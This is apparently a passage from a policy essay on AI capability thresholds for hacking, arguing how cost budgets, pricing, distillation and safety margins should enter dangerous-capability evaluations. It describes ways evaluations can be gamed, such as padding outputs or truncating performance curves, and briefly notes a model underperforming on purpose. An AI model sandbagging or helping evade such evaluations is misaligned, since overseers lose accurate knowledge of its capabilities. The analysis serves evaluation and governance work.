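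If capability is measured under a fixed budget, a developer can try to keep a system below the threshold by choosing a small budget or, if the budget is in dollars, by raising the system's price. Raising the price works much better for weak systems than for strong ones. With a $1,000 budget, the agent would stay above the threshold until the developer charged more than $500 a try, a hundred times the original price, because two tries give it a 64% chance of success.

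The developer's price and the overhead of its safeguards are also irrelevant to someone who has stolen the weights. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, but a thief wouldn't run the monitor. An evaluator should therefore use the cheapest way the attacker could run the model, even if the developer never offers that option for sale.

An efficiency-weighted measure is easier to cheat. If the developer makes the agent write nine times as much text as it needs on each try, the cost per success rises from $12.50 to $112.50 and the agent drops below the threshold. Its ability hasn't changed, and a user who found a way to skip the extra text would bring the cost back down to $12.50.

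Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates another loophole. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model distilled from one that was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to think its capability has increased significantly. This makes sense under a peak measure, because a distilled copy usually can't do more than the original. But developers distil models mainly to make them cheaper to run. If a threshold depends on cost, a copy can cross it even though the original didn't, so OpenAI would have to drop the exemption.

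A developer that publishes a performance curve can end it just before it rises, or run the tests with a poor agent design. A regulator could prevent the first by setting the range of budgets, and make the second harder by letting outsiders rerun the tests with their own software.

A model might also perform badly on purpose without its developer's involvement. OpenAI's approach is to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to assume a "conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. This approach is sensible under any of the four ways of counting.

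### Whether a peak measure flags everything

Critics of a peak measure can object that any system succeeds with enough money. A program that types at random would eventually write the exploit, so it would count as dangerously capable at hacking under a measure that excludes cost.

This is true only if the budget is unlimited. Blind enumeration is hopeless here, as it would have been for the Navier–Stokes proof. Even if the exploit were just 100 characters long, with 64 choices for each character, and a dollar bought a trillion tries, spending $1 million would give a chance of less than 1 in 10^160 of finding it.

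The objection is stronger for weak models that are cheap to run. Suppose a model succeeds once in a million tries at ten cents a try. With $1 million, it gets 10 million tries and almost certainly succeeds. A peak measure would put it above the threshold along with the agent, although few people would call it good at hacking.

Whether that is a false alarm depends again on the price of human labour. If the attacker can hire a specialist to write the same exploit for $30,000, neither the weak model nor the searcher adds much, because a 50% chance of success costs about $69,000 with the weak model and $34,650 with the searcher. After the tenfold price fall, the same chance costs $3,465 with the searcher, which then adds a good deal. OpenAI makes this comparison when it decides which dangers to track. If it also did so in the threshold itself, it would avoid most false alarms without giving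 less credit to expensive successes.

OpenAI's record also counts against the objection. OpenAI tests models at their highest settings and sets no cost limit in its hacking threshold, yet it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and Astra was the first model it rated Critical. This is partly because the task is hard and partly because every evaluator has a spending limit. Stating the budget would at least show what that limit was.

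### A threshold that names an actor and a budget

A threshold combining these points could require the developer to add safeguards if a small criminal group of ordinary programmers, with $10,000 and three months, would have at least an even chance of using the model to produce a working exploit for the pump software that a water company currently runs. The threshold would apply only if the group couldn't do this for the same money without the model. The $10,000 would cover training examples as well as computation, at the lowest prices the group could get. Evaluators would test with ten times the budget as a safety margin.

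OpenAI and the Code of Practice already ask for safety margins, but neither specifies their size. METR's (2025) outline of a safety framework, based partly on the Code, also lists "appropriate safety margins" without a number. Evaluators know how to apply a margin stated in dollars.

The next table gives the chance of success for this group and for an amateur with $100, at the original prices. It assumes both can train the model if they can pay for the examples.

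| System | Amateur, $100 | Amateur with margin, $1,000 | Group, $10,000 | Group with margin, $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, flaws unrepaired | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Table, flaws repaired | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Searcher | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Learner | 0% | 0% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Agent | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |

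The agent crosses the threshold for both actors. The searcher crosses it only for the group, and only because of the margin. If prices fell tenfold, the group's own $10,000 would give it the 86% chance, so the margin gives warning before such a fall happens. It would also give warning before somebody discovered a prompt that raised the searcher's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but a tenfold margin can't cover both improvements at once.

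The learner crosses the threshold for the group if the weights are public or the developer sells a training service. If neither is true, the group would have to fit the 200 examples into a prompt, and the evaluator should test whether that works. A developer could then keep the learner below the threshold by restricting who can train it, which would actually reduce the danger.

The table also crosses the threshold where companies haven't repaired the flaws, but it needs a different response from the agent. Halting development would do little about exploits for flaws that are already public, so it is better to block those answers and get the software repaired.

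A frontier developer can afford to apply this threshold. By the 4.3 rule, ruling out an even chance at $100,000 would cost about $430,000 per target. For a government with $20 million, the same margin would require the developer to test at $200 million and spend about $860 million on each target. No developer will do that, so it would have to rely on partial progress, such as how many steps of an attack the model completes, and treat the threshold as crossed if the evidence remained unclear. Similarly, OpenAI tightened its security in August before it had reached a conclusion about Astra.

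The even-chance threshold is the weakest part of the proposal, because it ignores how many attackers there are. One amateur with $100 has a 0.2% chance with the searcher. If 1,000 amateurs each spent $100, two of them would succeed on average, even though the searcher is far below the threshold for each one. To keep the expected number of successes below one, the threshold for amateurs would have to be 0.1%, which the searcher would cross at its original price.
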